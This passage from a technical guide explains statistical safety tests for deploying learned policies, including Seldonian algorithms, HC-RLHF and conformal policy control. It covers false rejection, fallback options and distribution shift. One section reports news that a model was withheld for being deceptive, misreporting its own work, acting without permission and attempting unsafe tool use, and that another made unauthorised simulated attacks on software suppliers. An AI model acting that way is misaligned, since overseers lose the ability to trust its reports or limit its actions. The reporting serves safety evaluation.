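| 2,400 | B | 99% | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | A | 86% | 18.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The total loss falls from 5.3 deliveries an hour to 1.1 as the number of test runs grows, but the rejection rate alone does not show the size of the loss. With 2,400 runs, the test rejects almost nothing, yet the warehouse still loses two deliveries an hour because the operators were too cautious to submit A. A team that reports a high pass rate may be submitting policies that are much milder than necessary.

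### What reduces these costs

Several changes make good policies more likely to pass, which also lets the team submit less cautious policies. Some of these changes preserve the guarantee and others weaken it. The figures below are for the controller with a true rate of 3%, a limit of 5% and 80% power, unless the table gives other values.

| Change | Effect | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
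| More test runs | Four times the runs halve the margin needed | None |
| An estimate with lower variance | Halving σ cuts the runs needed by three quarters | None if the estimate is unbiased and the bound is valid |
| A tighter valid bound | The exact bound needs about 600 runs and Hoeffding's inequality about 4,700 | None |
| A better split between selection and test data | Depends on how hard it is to tell the candidates apart | None if the split is fixed in advance |
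| An approximate bound, such as the t-test or the bootstrap | Often a large saving when violations are rare or weights are large | The error rate may exceed δ |
| Raising δ from 5% to 10% | About 27% fewer runs by the formula | Twice as many false acceptances allowed |
| Raising the limit from 5% to 6% | 200 runs instead of 450 by the formula | More harm allowed |

The easiest improvement is usually to use a tighter valid bound, because that requires only a different calculation on the same data. Selecting the candidate policy more carefully, such as by keeping it near the baseline, can also help.

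How much data an approximate bound saves depends on the problem. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues used synthetic data to compare two versions of an algorithm that predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for their résumés. The average prediction errors for two groups of applicants could differ by no more than 0.1. The version with a strict bound needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the version with an approximate bound needed about 10,000.

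In 200 trials at each data size, the strict version never returned a solution that broke the constraint, and the approximate version returned one in fewer than the allowed 5% of trials. The approximation was therefore safe here and needed one thirtieth of the data. But the average prediction error in a large sample is approximately normally distributed, whereas the average of rare violations in 200 cart runs is not.

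### False rejection in the insulin experiment

Few published experiments measure false rejection directly. DEPLOY-RL's coverage, for example, counts rejections as successful decisions. The insulin experiment is more useful because it shows how often the procedure returned a new policy as the data grew.

The policy in this experiment is a formula for the insulin dose before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrates in the meal ÷ CR

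CF and CR are two numbers that a physician has to tune for each patient. Thomas and colleagues assumed that the physician proposes a range for each and that the system draws a new pair from these ranges every day. They considered 27 narrower sets of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area, to find one that improves blood glucose control without making low blood sugar more common.

Because the 27 candidates were fixed in advance, the procedure could use all the data to test each one. It divided δ (5%) among 28 confidence bounds, one for each candidate and one for the baseline. The standard method used the same estimates but returned the candidate with the best predicted control.

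Thomas and colleagues ran both methods 200 times for one simulated adult.

| | Standard method | Method with the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a changed policy | Always | Sometimes after one month of data, frequently after about 75 days, always after about five months |
| Made low blood sugar more common | Often when data were scarce, and in at most about 5% of trials from roughly 75 days | Never |

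Each time the procedure returned No Solution Found in this experiment, it had falsely rejected at least one policy that met the constraint. With enough data, it always found such a policy, so the list must have contained at least one from the start. For the first few weeks, the patient therefore usually stayed on the physician's original settings, although better ones were on the list.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside, because the safety test began to pass policies frequently around when the standard method became reliable. This is fair for this patient, but it also means the test provided most of its benefit in the first 75 days. Without a safety test, a physician would not know when that period had ended for a particular patient.

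No Solution Found can also be the right answer. In another version, where the constraint was that patients must not spend more time with high blood sugar, the procedure returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. A check of the 27 candidates showed that none was a good policy, because each either broke this constraint or made overall control worse. A high rate of No Solution Found is therefore evidence of excessive caution only if an acceptable policy is known to have existed.

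The way the constraint measured low blood sugar also affected how much data the procedure needed. The original constraint penalized each minute of low blood sugar more heavily the more severe it was. When Thomas and colleagues instead used the share of time below 70 mg/dL, the procedure needed more data. They suggest this is because the graded penalty also registers slightly low readings, so more of the data carry information about the policy. For the carts, recording the closest distance in each run might help in the same way, though it would change the requirement.

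The procedure used a model of the patient only to reduce the variance of its estimates from the real data. The model was inaccurate enough that its recommended settings would have caused frequent low blood sugar. Without the model, the results were similar but slightly weaker, and the rate of unsafe policies stayed well below 5%.

The evidence is limited to simulated patients and a very simple policy. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each combination of patient and constraint, and observed failure rates well below 5% throughout. But even if none of the 32 trials failed, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 9%. The 200 trials for the first patient give a tighter upper bound of 1.5% at each data size.

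### Caution when predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also tested their approach on classification, using records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The classifiers predicted from nine entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0. A classifier makes one prediction at a time, unlike a controller, but the safety test and its two kinds of error are the same.

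The constraint limited unfair differences between male and female students. The experiment used five definitions of fairness in turn. One, for example, required the shares of men and women predicted to do well to differ by at most 15 percentage points. Each combination of definition and data size had 250 trials, with δ at 5%. The trials measured how often each method returned a classifier, how accurate the classifier was, and how often it broke the constraint.

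Ordinary classifiers always returned a solution, usually an unfair one, regardless of the amount of data. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, also always returned a solution, but when data were scarce their solutions were often unfair, even under the definitions they were designed for. The Seldonian method, with either strict or approximate bounds, kept its failure rate below 5% under all five definitions of fairness.

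In exchange, the Seldonian methods returned fewer solutions and, in some cases, less accurate ones. Both drawbacks shrank as the data grew. With enough data, the methods consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

A related experiment on the same records shows that caution can slightly reduce accuracy even when no solution is rejected. The algorithm had to predict the grade average itself, and its average prediction errors for men and women could differ by at most 0.05 grade points. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The Seldonian versions reduced the difference to between 0.01 and 0.03 points, but their overall errors were slightly larger.

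The Seldonian versions returned a solution in all 43,303 repetitions, but this is weak evidence of how often they would reject a good one. Each repetition left out a single student, so the data sets were almost identical and the result is effectively one pass with a very large sample.

### Whether some policy eventually passes

If enough data can always prevent false rejections, the harm done by caution depends on sample size. Some algorithms have been proved to have this property. RobinHood, a 2019 algorithm that learns one-step decisions such as whether to approve a loan, is guaranteed to be consistent, which means that if an acceptable policy exists, the probability of returning No Solution Found goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

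The proof follows the steps of the procedure:

1. **The predicted bounds become accurate.** For every policy, the upper bound that RobinHood predicts during candidate selection approaches the true cost.
2. **Selection finds a policy within the limit.** RobinHood gives a policy its estimated reward if it is likely to pass. Otherwise, it gives the policy a score below the lowest reward, minus the predicted violation. With enough data, a policy that breaks the limit can therefore no longer win.
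3. **The test passes it.** The bound from the test data also approaches the true cost, which is now a fixed distance below the limit, so the bound eventually falls below the limit too.

The proof mainly requires that at least one policy is inside the limit by more than a small fixed amount, so it gives no guarantee if the best available policies are exactly at the limit. This agrees with the power formula, which gives such a policy a pass rate of only δ however many runs the test uses.

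Consistency is a weak guarantee in practice because it doesn't specify how much data is enough. As a rough estimate from the power formula, a test needs thousands of runs if the best policy is one percentage point inside a 5% limit, and hundreds of thousands if it is a tenth of a point inside. The guarantee is also only that the algorithm returns some policy, not necessarily the best one.

The proof also assumes that the search finds the policy with the highest score. RobinHood uses a general-purpose search that does not use gradients, and *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that this makes the algorithm hard to apply to large, high-dimensional data sets. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the search could miss acceptable policies no matter how much data it had.

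RobinHood's loan experiments are consistent with the theory. As the training set grew to about 400 samples, the rewards of its solutions steadily approached those of methods without a safety test. But one experiment allowed approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 23 percentage points, which made the safety test easier to pass with so little data.

### Training a language model to pass

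Language models are too large for that kind of search, so the team has to build the caution into training. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, does this. It builds on Safe RLHF, which maximises a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score from the cost model within a limit.

HC-RLHF replaces that limit with a pessimistic one during training:

measured mean cost + K × measured standard deviation ≤ τ

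K = 4 × t_B ÷ √B + 2 × t_n ÷ √n

B is the number of responses in one training batch, and n is the number in the final test. The t values come from Student's t-test at the chosen δ. The first term allows for noise in the small batches. The second is twice the margin the test will add, much like the doubled margin in the cart example. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because those values worked well in their experiments.

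The first term can make the training limit much stricter than the test requires. If a batch has 64 responses, the test has 4,000 and δ is 10%, then K is about 0.69, and the test accounts for only 0.04 of that. A model that just meets the pessimistic limit is more than two thirds of a standard deviation inside the real limit, while the test's own margin is 0.02 standard deviations. Such a model would almost certainly pass, but it might be milder than necessary.

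In the experiments, HC-RLHF produced more helpful models than Safe RLHF, although one would expect the opposite. Chittepu and colleagues first compared responses using the learned helpfulness score. When both methods gave a safe response, HC-RLHF's scored higher 70% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and 92% of the time for a Qwen model of the same size.

They also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge responses from the two Llama models.

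| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 test prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 test prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, prompts on sensitive topics | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The difference in helpfulness is too large to be due to chance in the choice of the 100 prompts, but the other two differences could be. However, the comparison covers only one trained model per method, and training the same model again can give different results.

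A stricter constraint can never raise the best achievable value of the training objective, because every model that meets the strict limit also meets the looser one. If HC-RLHF's models really are better, its training must have come closer to its own optimum, or the objective must be an imperfect measure of what GPT-4 prefers. A team that trained equally well under the looser limit might do even better, so these figures do not show that caution does not reduce performance.

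### How much the language model results prove

HC-RLHF seems clearly better in the comparison across safety limits, where a lower limit is stricter. Chittepu and colleagues trained the Llama model with 72,000 samples, set aside 4,000 for the safety test, and checked the results on a large held-out data set.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
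| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This comparison has only one trial per limit, and it doesn't separate the effect of the safety test from the effect of the pessimistic training limit. Training Safe RLHF with a lower limit and no test might have produced the same successes.

The 30 repetitions on a smaller model also give limited evidence, although none returned an unsafe policy. Each used 1,000 training samples, resampled from the same data, and a limit of 0. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%, which barely confirms the δ of 10%.

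Every candidate passed, so the test never had to stop an unsafe model. The results are therefore evidence that the pessimistic training limit works, but they provide hardly any evidence about the test, except that its false rejection rate was below about 10% by the same calculation. However, a limit of 0 was the loosest of the five, and the power formula predicts more rejections for models closer to their limit.

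A larger weakness is that the same cost model is used to train the language model, score its responses for the test and evaluate the final result. If the cost model wrongly gives a low score to some kind of harmful response, training can push the language model towards such responses, and the test will count them as safe. More test data would make the operators more certain of the wrong number. The only outside evidence on harm comes from GPT-4's judgements, which rated HC-RLHF as more harmful than Safe RLHF on 29 of 100 prompts.

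The limit τ is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked one as more harmful, and its training depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well, so a score of 0 does not necessarily separate harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. Before choosing τ for such a model, a team would have to collect human judgements of responses at different scores and decide what average score to accept.

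## What to do when no candidate passes

When a test returns No Solution Found, the operators know only that the confidence bound was above the safety limit. The chance that the candidate is unsafe also depends on what share of the candidates they usually test are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 controllers go through the 45-run test for the carts. If 900 are unsafe and violate the distance rule in 6% of runs, and 100 are safe and violate it in 1%, about 880 fail, and 4% of those are safe. If 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe, about 420 fail, and 78% of those are safe.

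A candidate can fail the safety test for four reasons. It may exceed the limit, or the test may have had too few runs to show that it doesn't. The constraints may conflict, so that no available policy meets them all. The search may also have overfitted, picking a candidate that did well on the selection data by luck. Operators should find out which cause applies before they respond, since more test data won't help if the constraints conflict.

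### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with the selection data, which the operators can study without spoiling anything.

1. **Check the predicted bounds.** If the predicted bound was above the limit for every policy, the failure was expected. The operators can then set the margin in the formula to zero, as if the test data were unlimited. If some policy's measured cost is within every limit, a larger test might pass it. If none is, they need a different policy.
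2. **Remove one constraint at a time.** If some policies meet each constraint alone but none meets them all, the constraints conflict, at least for these policies. Carts that wait long enough to avoid people may block the aisles, for example.
3. **Compare the test estimate and its bounds with the limit.** An estimate below the limit with an upper bound above it suggests too few runs. If even a lower confidence bound is above the limit, the candidate is very probably unsafe.
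4. **Compare the test estimate with the selection estimate.** A large gap suggests overfitting, or a change in conditions between the two data sets.

Controller B from the earlier example had a violation rate of 3.5% in the selection data and a predicted bound of 4.5%. Suppose the 3.5% came from 400 runs and B then fails its 600-run test. The table shows three ways this could happen, with 90% confidence for each bound.

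| Violations in 600 runs | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 4.3% | 3.3% | 5.4% | Too few runs |
| 33 | 5.5% | 4.3% | 6.7% | Unclear, though B is more likely unsafe than safe |
| 42 | 7.0% | 5.7% | 8.3% | B is unsafe and the selection data were misleading |

In the first row, if B's true rate equals the measured rate, B would need about 4,200 runs to have an 80% chance of passing. In the last row, the rate is twice what it was in the selection data. If the operators had considered only one controller, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so either the search favoured a controller that got lucky in the selection data or the conditions changed.

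The last two steps use up the test data, so the next candidate needs fresh ones.

### When the baseline is not a safe fallback

Rejecting a candidate protects people only if the baseline is acceptable. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, assume a baseline whose actions "can always be executed without risk". They call this very reasonable, since most companies already have a system in production. But having a system in production shows only that the company tolerates whatever harm it does. *Conformal Policy Control* makes the weaker assumption that the baseline's expected loss is within the limit, which operators can check against their logs.

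If the baseline is above the limit, waiting also causes harm. At about 3,460 deliveries a week, an old controller with a violation rate of 8% causes about 277 close passes, compared with 104 for a candidate with a true rate of 3%. Each extra week spent testing that candidate leads to about 173 more close passes than deploying it would.

The operators then need a third option, such as a lower speed cap, a person walking with each cart, or stopping the carts. Most stopgaps need their own evidence of safety, but stopping the carts does not, because a parked cart cannot run into anyone.

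Sometimes there is no baseline. In a new warehouse, rejecting the candidate might mean that people move the goods by hand. People pushing heavy loads also have accidents, so the operators should compare the candidate with what would happen without it.

### What each response does to the guarantee

**Collecting more data under the baseline** preserves the guarantee if the next test uses fresh data and its own share of the error allowance. More data help when the estimate is below the limit, but logged data may accumulate too slowly. If the two policies differ as much as those in the crossing example and each delivery has one crossing, it takes about 5,800 logged deliveries to provide as much information as 4,200 direct runs. With 20 crossings per delivery, it takes about 2.4 million, which the warehouse would need nearly 14 years to log.

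**Retraining with a larger margin** also preserves the guarantee under the same conditions, but it reduces performance. If the operators replace controller B with the milder controller C, they lose two deliveries an hour.

**Narrowing the conditions of use** gives a guarantee that covers only the narrower conditions. If a candidate is safe in the aisles but not in the loading bay, the operators could use it only in the aisles and keep the baseline in the bay. They have to test this new arrangement on fresh data, including the handovers between the two controllers.

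Fresh data matter here because some zones in a failed test will look safe by luck. If a controller's true violation rate is 6% in each of ten zones and the test has 20 runs per zone, about three zones will show no violations. A team that approved the controller for those three zones would still face a 6% violation rate in them.

**Relaxing the limit** allows more harm, so it needs a reason that would have justified it before the test. Suppose a year of camera recordings shows that one close pass in 20,000 ends in contact, rather than the one in 10,000 the operators had assumed. A limit of 10% then allows 0.9 contacts a year, the same number they had expected under the old limit of 5%. Another good reason is a baseline that is worse than the candidate. If the old carts have a violation rate of 8%, a candidate that meets a limit of 6.5% would reduce harm even though it fails the 5% limit. The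 operators should record the old limit, the new one, the reason and the failed result, then test on fresh data. Any guarantee from that test applies only to the new limit.

### Acting only when confident

Another response is to use the learned policy only when it is reliable and otherwise hand control to a conventional controller or a person. DEPLOY-RL's abstain option does this for a whole policy, but a system can also abstain on individual decisions.

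*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with its own language model for clinical questions. At most 5% of the released answers may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree is its confidence score. The method runs a separate betting test, like the sequential test for the carts, for each of 15 confidence thresholds. Each test counts only the answers that its threshold would release. The hospital uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and if none has passed, it releases nothing.

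A strict limit on the failure rate can delay release for a long time. With δ at 5% and a correction for 15 thresholds, a threshold passes only when its capital reaches about 490. The stake depends on how far the failure rate has been below the limit, so a strict limit keeps it small. Even if no answer fails, each one raises the capital by only 0.28%, and the model would have to produce about 2,240 answers without a failure before the hospital released any. With a limit of 20%, it would need only about 100.

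With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so the hospital can check it continuously. But the guarantee allows the share of failed answers to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as more answers are released. It also assumes that more confident answers fail less often, and the hospital has to calibrate the confidence scores on separate data to make this true.

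Khosravi and Huo report results from 480 simulated streams of questions on eight benchmarks, 160 streams with deliberate changes in the questions, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept training during use. Their method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee and still released answers in every setting. It is most useful when the automatic check is too slow to run before release. If the check finishes in time, the hospital can withhold every answer that fails.

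### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

The operators can also give the candidate only some of the work. If a random share s of deliveries goes to the candidate and the rest to the baseline, the overall violation rate is

s × (candidate's rate) + (1 − s) × (baseline's rate)

Suppose controller B has an upper bound of 8.3%, as in the last row of the earlier table, and the baseline has an upper bound of 2%. If both bounds are right, the overall rate is at most 5% when B makes no more than 47% of the deliveries. The operators may choose B's share after seeing the results, because the calculation holds for every share. With δ at 10% for each bound, the probability that both are right is at least 80%.

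This arrangement satisfies a limit on the average, but someone who meets a cart controlled by B may still face a risk of 8.3%. If the limit is meant to protect each person in each delivery, mixing doesn't solve the problem.

The results of mixing the two policies' actions within a delivery are less predictable. If one controller would pass a person on the left and the other on the right, a cart that switches between them could drive straight at the person. The formula above doesn't apply to the mixture, so the operators have to evaluate it separately.

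### Conformal policy control

*Conformal Policy Control*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a method for choosing how far a mixed policy may depart from a safe one. The method needs a safe policy, a new policy optimised for reward, and records of the safe policy's actions and losses. It has three steps.

**Cap the likelihood ratio.** For each action, the method divides the new policy's probability by the safe policy's and limits the result to a cap β:

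π_β(action | state) is proportional to min( π_new(action | state), β × π_safe(action | state) )

Raising the cap from very low to very high moves the result from the safe policy to the new one. Unlike a fixed mixture, the cap lowers the probability only of actions that the new policy takes much more often than the safe one does.

**Calibrate the cap.** The safe policy's records show how risky each cap would be. Each record i gets an importance weight wᵢ, as in off-policy evaluation, with the capped policy as the candidate and the safe policy as the baseline. The calculation adds one imaginary record with the largest possible weight w_max and the largest possible loss b. A cap qualifies if

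( Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × b ) ÷ ( Σ wᵢ + w_max ) ≤ τ

The search tests caps from lowest to highest and stops at the first one that doesn't qualify. It then uses the last cap that qualified, or the safe policy if none did.

Suppose a safe cart controller waits at a crossing 60% of the time, and a faster new one waits only 20% of the time. In 1,000 deliveries under the safe controller, there were close passes in 6 of the 600 runs with a wait and 32 of the 400 without one. With a limit of 5%, the search gives these results:

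| Cap β | Waits | Goes | Estimated risk with the imaginary record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (safe policy) | 60% | 40% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 58% | 5.2% |
| 2 (new policy) | 20% | 80% | 6.8% |

If the grid has steps of 0.1, the chosen cap is 0.6. The new controller would fail the limit without the cap, but the capped version can run, and it goes without waiting more often than the old controller.

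**Enforce the cap by rejection sampling.** The system draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β × π_safe ÷ π_new )

If the cart rejects a proposed action, it draws another. With a cap of 0.6, it accepts every proposal to wait and 30% of the proposals to go. That is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, of all proposals, so each decision takes 2.3 draws on average. Of the accepted actions, 55% are to go, which matches the table. The method doesn't need to add up probabilities over all possible actions, which would be impossible for a language model's output. It also requires no retraining, so a team can change the cap and reuse both policies.

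The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ τ + max(τ, b − τ) × ε

Here ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one record is replaced. If the cap changes by 1% on average, a limit of 5% becomes a guarantee of 5.95%. The proof also assumes exact weights. These take too much computation when the policy has changed several times, so the paper approximates them, which makes the guarantee approximate too. The environment also has to stay the same. For long runs, the weights would grow as they do in other off-policy methods.

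### What the experiments found

The paper's first experiment tests a related method that doesn't use the policy cap. The researchers split answers to medical questions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, into separate claims and kept only those with a confidence score above a threshold. The loss was the share of kept claims that were false. For every target they tried, the average loss over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below that target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including *Learn then Test*.

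The second experiment does use the cap. A model learned to predict numerical outcomes from three data sets on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. At each step, a policy chose which record to learn from next, favouring those the model was least certain about. The researchers artificially made many of those records off limits. The capped policy kept violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the cap.

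In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in a synthetic task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences are infeasible, like a protein that no cell can produce. Without the cap, over 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. With limits above 60%, the search was more stable and found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

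Moderate risk control can therefore improve performance, but this finding applies to a particular kind of constraint. An infeasible sequence wastes an evaluation, so avoiding it directly helps the search, but a cart that passes close to someone usually still delivers on time. A limit above 60% is also far looser than any limit for preventing injuries, so the result doesn't show that a 5% limit would improve performance.

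### Expected loss and confidence

Conformal policy control caps the expected loss averaged over the calibration data sets the operators might have collected. The safety test in the four-step check instead caps the probability of deploying a policy that exceeds the limit, and either guarantee can hold without the other.

Suppose a procedure returns a policy with a violation rate of 3% nine times out of ten and 23% the tenth time. The average is 5%, so the procedure meets an expected-loss limit of 5%. But it deploys a policy above the limit 10% of the time, which exceeds an error allowance of 5%. Now suppose another procedure returns a policy with a violation rate of exactly 5% in 95% of cases and 100% in the rest. It satisfies the error allowance, but its average violation rate is 9.75%.

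Markov's inequality converts an expected-loss guarantee into a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ, because the chance that the loss exceeds τ is at most the expected loss divided by τ. To keep the loss within 5% with δ at 10%, the expected loss would have to be at most 0.5%, a tenth of the original limit, which would remove much of the method's advantage.

The expected-loss guarantee suits harms that add up over many deployments, such as wasted experiments. If one bad deployment could be disastrous, a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ is more appropriate. The paper also distinguishes certification, where a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy or return none, from regulation, where the cap can make an unsafe policy usable by changing what it does.

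### Switching in stages

A team can start by leaving the baseline in control and logging what the candidate would have done. This is harmless and shows how often the two policies disagree. But the team sees only the results of the baseline's actions, so it still needs off-policy evaluation to estimate the candidate's performance.

Jagerman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called SEA (Safe Exploration Algorithm). It is for contextual bandits, which are tasks with one decision at a time, such as ranking documents for a search query. The baseline acts first, while a new policy learns from its logs. After each decision, the algorithm estimates the average reward of both policies and switches when

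lower bound for the new policy ≥ upper bound for the policy in use

The new policy then takes over, and its logs show the results of actions that the baseline rarely took. The algorithm keeps learning from these logs and may switch policies again.

In the one-crossing example, where the baseline has a violation rate of 7.2% and the candidate 3.3%, the reward could be 1 for a safe run and 0 otherwise. If those measured rates are exact and δ is 5%, the two bounds from the paper's formula would separate after about 5,900 logged deliveries, which the warehouse makes in 12 days.

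In experiments on text classification and document retrieval, Jagerman and colleagues report that SEA never performed worse than the baseline. It earned more reward during training than purely offline or online methods, and it learned better policies than offline methods did.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. SEA is guaranteed only to avoid deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ at any given time, but it checks after every decision, so the chance of an error at some point can exceed 2δ. SEA also computes the new policy's bound from the same records that trained the policy. The proof doesn't address this, and it relies on a theorem for policies chosen independently of the data. Separate test data and a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously would fix both problems, though SEA would then switch to the new policy later.

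A cautious team could add a stage in which the candidate controls a small share of runs. If the baseline's violation rate is 2% and the candidate makes 10% of the deliveries, the overall rate exceeds 5% only if the candidate's rate is above 32%. The operators would have 600 runs by the candidate in less than two weeks and would no longer need importance weights.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a language model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people intend. The model was more deceptive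 than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra involved a trade-off that resembles a conflict between constraints. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to become "lazy" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on describing its own work.

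The fallback was the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, and the evidence about its safety is mixed. OpenAI says it stays within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Withholding the new model therefore avoided increasing some risks but left existing ones in place.

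OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article does not say whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 further to produce the new model, or how GPT-6.2 did on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

These reports give no numerical limit, number of test runs or error allowance. No known public analysis estimates how often OpenAI's tests would reject an acceptable model, so outsiders cannot tell how likely the decision is to have been a false rejection.

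## When a policy passes and is still unsafe in use

A policy can pass the safety test and still exceed the limit in use. One cause is luck in the sample. For example, a cart controller with a violation rate of 6% sometimes completes 45 test runs without a violation. The error allowance δ limits how often that happens, but it doesn't cover other causes. Conditions may change after the test, the simulator may differ from the warehouse, the cost function may leave out part of the harm, or the policy may behave differently during a test.

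More test runs reduce only the sampling error. After 4,500 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.05% with δ at 10%. But if those runs took place in a simulator where people always step aside, the bound does not apply to a floor where they don't.

### Changed conditions

The earlier controller had a violation rate of 2% in the aisles and 30% in the loading bay, or 4.8% overall. If the bay's share of deliveries rises from 10% to 20%, the overall rate becomes 7.6%, although the controller is the same and the test result was correct. Even a rise in the bay's share to 10.8% would put the overall rate above the limit.

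Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, calls this kind of change demographic shift. The mix of groups changes, but what happens within each group stays the same. His groups are people of different races or sexes, but the mathematics applies equally to warehouse zones.

If the operators know the new mix, they can reweight the old test runs by importance sampling. Each run's weight is its zone's share of runs in use divided by that zone's share of runs in the test. Suppose the test had 900 aisle runs with 18 violations and 100 bay runs with 30. If bay runs will make up 20% of runs in use, each bay run gets a weight of 2 and each aisle run a weight of 0.89. The estimated violation rate is (18 × 0.89 + 30 × 2) ÷ 1,000, or 7.6%. The operators then compute the usual confidence bound from the weighted costs.

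When a requirement covers only certain runs, such as deliveries in which the cart meets a person, the shares are calculated from those runs alone. If carts meet people in 20% of aisle deliveries and 60% of bay deliveries, the bay's share of such runs rises from 25% to 43%, and its weight is 1.7 instead of 2.

Operators rarely know the future mix exactly, so Giguere's method also lets them give a range for each group's share. The procedure searches those ranges for the mix with the highest confidence bound, and the policy passes only if that bound is within the limit. If the true mix is within the ranges, its bound cannot be higher than the one tested. If operators know nothing about the future mix, the worst case puts every delivery in the worst zone, which amounts to applying the limit to each zone separately.

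This protection makes good policies harder to pass. Consider a safer controller with rates of 2% in the aisles and 10% in the bay. Its overall rate is 2.8% under the current mix and 3.6% if the bay's share doubles to 20%. With a limit of 5% and δ at 5%, the power formula shows that it needs about 350 runs for an 80% chance of passing under the current mix. It needs about 1,670 for the same chance at the doubled share, because the margin is smaller and the weights make the results more variable. The operators could reduce that number by testing more often in the bay.

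Giguere measured this effect using the Brazilian student records, again with limits on unfairness between men and women. This time the racial mix of the students could change after deployment. For example, a group that made up 10% of the original students could make up anywhere from 7% to 37% of later ones. For each trained classifier, Giguere searched the allowed range for the racial mix that made the classifier most unfair.

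The ordinary Seldonian classifiers were fair under the original mix but often unfair under the new one, failing more often than the allowed 5%. Those trained and tested with the shift-robust bounds stayed fair. With only 25 trials, though, even a method with no observed failures could have a true failure rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

The robust version based on Hoeffding's inequality did not return a classifier at any data size. With enough data, the version based on the t-test consistently returned one, though it usually needed more data than the ordinary method. In most experiments, the stricter requirement lowered the best achievable accuracy by about five percentage points, and the classifiers the method found were even less accurate.

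Smaller margins help explain that further loss. Under one definition of fairness, the most accurate classifier that was fair under the original mix was inside the limit by 0.0126. The most accurate classifier that was also fair under every allowed mix was inside the limit by only 0.0021. By the power formula, a margin one sixth as large requires 36 times as much data, even before the weights add any variance.

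The loss is not always this large. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), Giguere, Metevier and colleagues tested the t-test version on US census records. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year while the balance of men and women changed. They report no loss of accuracy once there was enough training data.

Both versions fail if behaviour within a group changes. If new forklift drivers take over in the loading bay and the controller's violation rate there rises from 10% to 30%, no reweighting of the old runs will reveal the increase.

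For changes that don't fit any list of groups, Giguere uses a limit on the total difference between test and use. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over conditions in use, of ln(probability in use ÷ probability in the test). If it is at most ε, then

expected cost in use ≤ μ + the minimum over c > 0 of [ ε + ln E( e^(c × (C − μ)) ) ] ÷ c

C is the cost of a run, and μ is its mean under the test conditions. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the whole change goes toward making runs that go wrong more likely.

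For the carts, an ε of 0.01 is about the size of the change when the bay's share goes from 10% to 14.5%. With a change that size, a controller with a 3% violation rate in the test could reach 5.7% in use. To guarantee a rate of no more than 5% in use, the test has to show a rate just under 2.5%, which takes 92 runs without a violation instead of 45.

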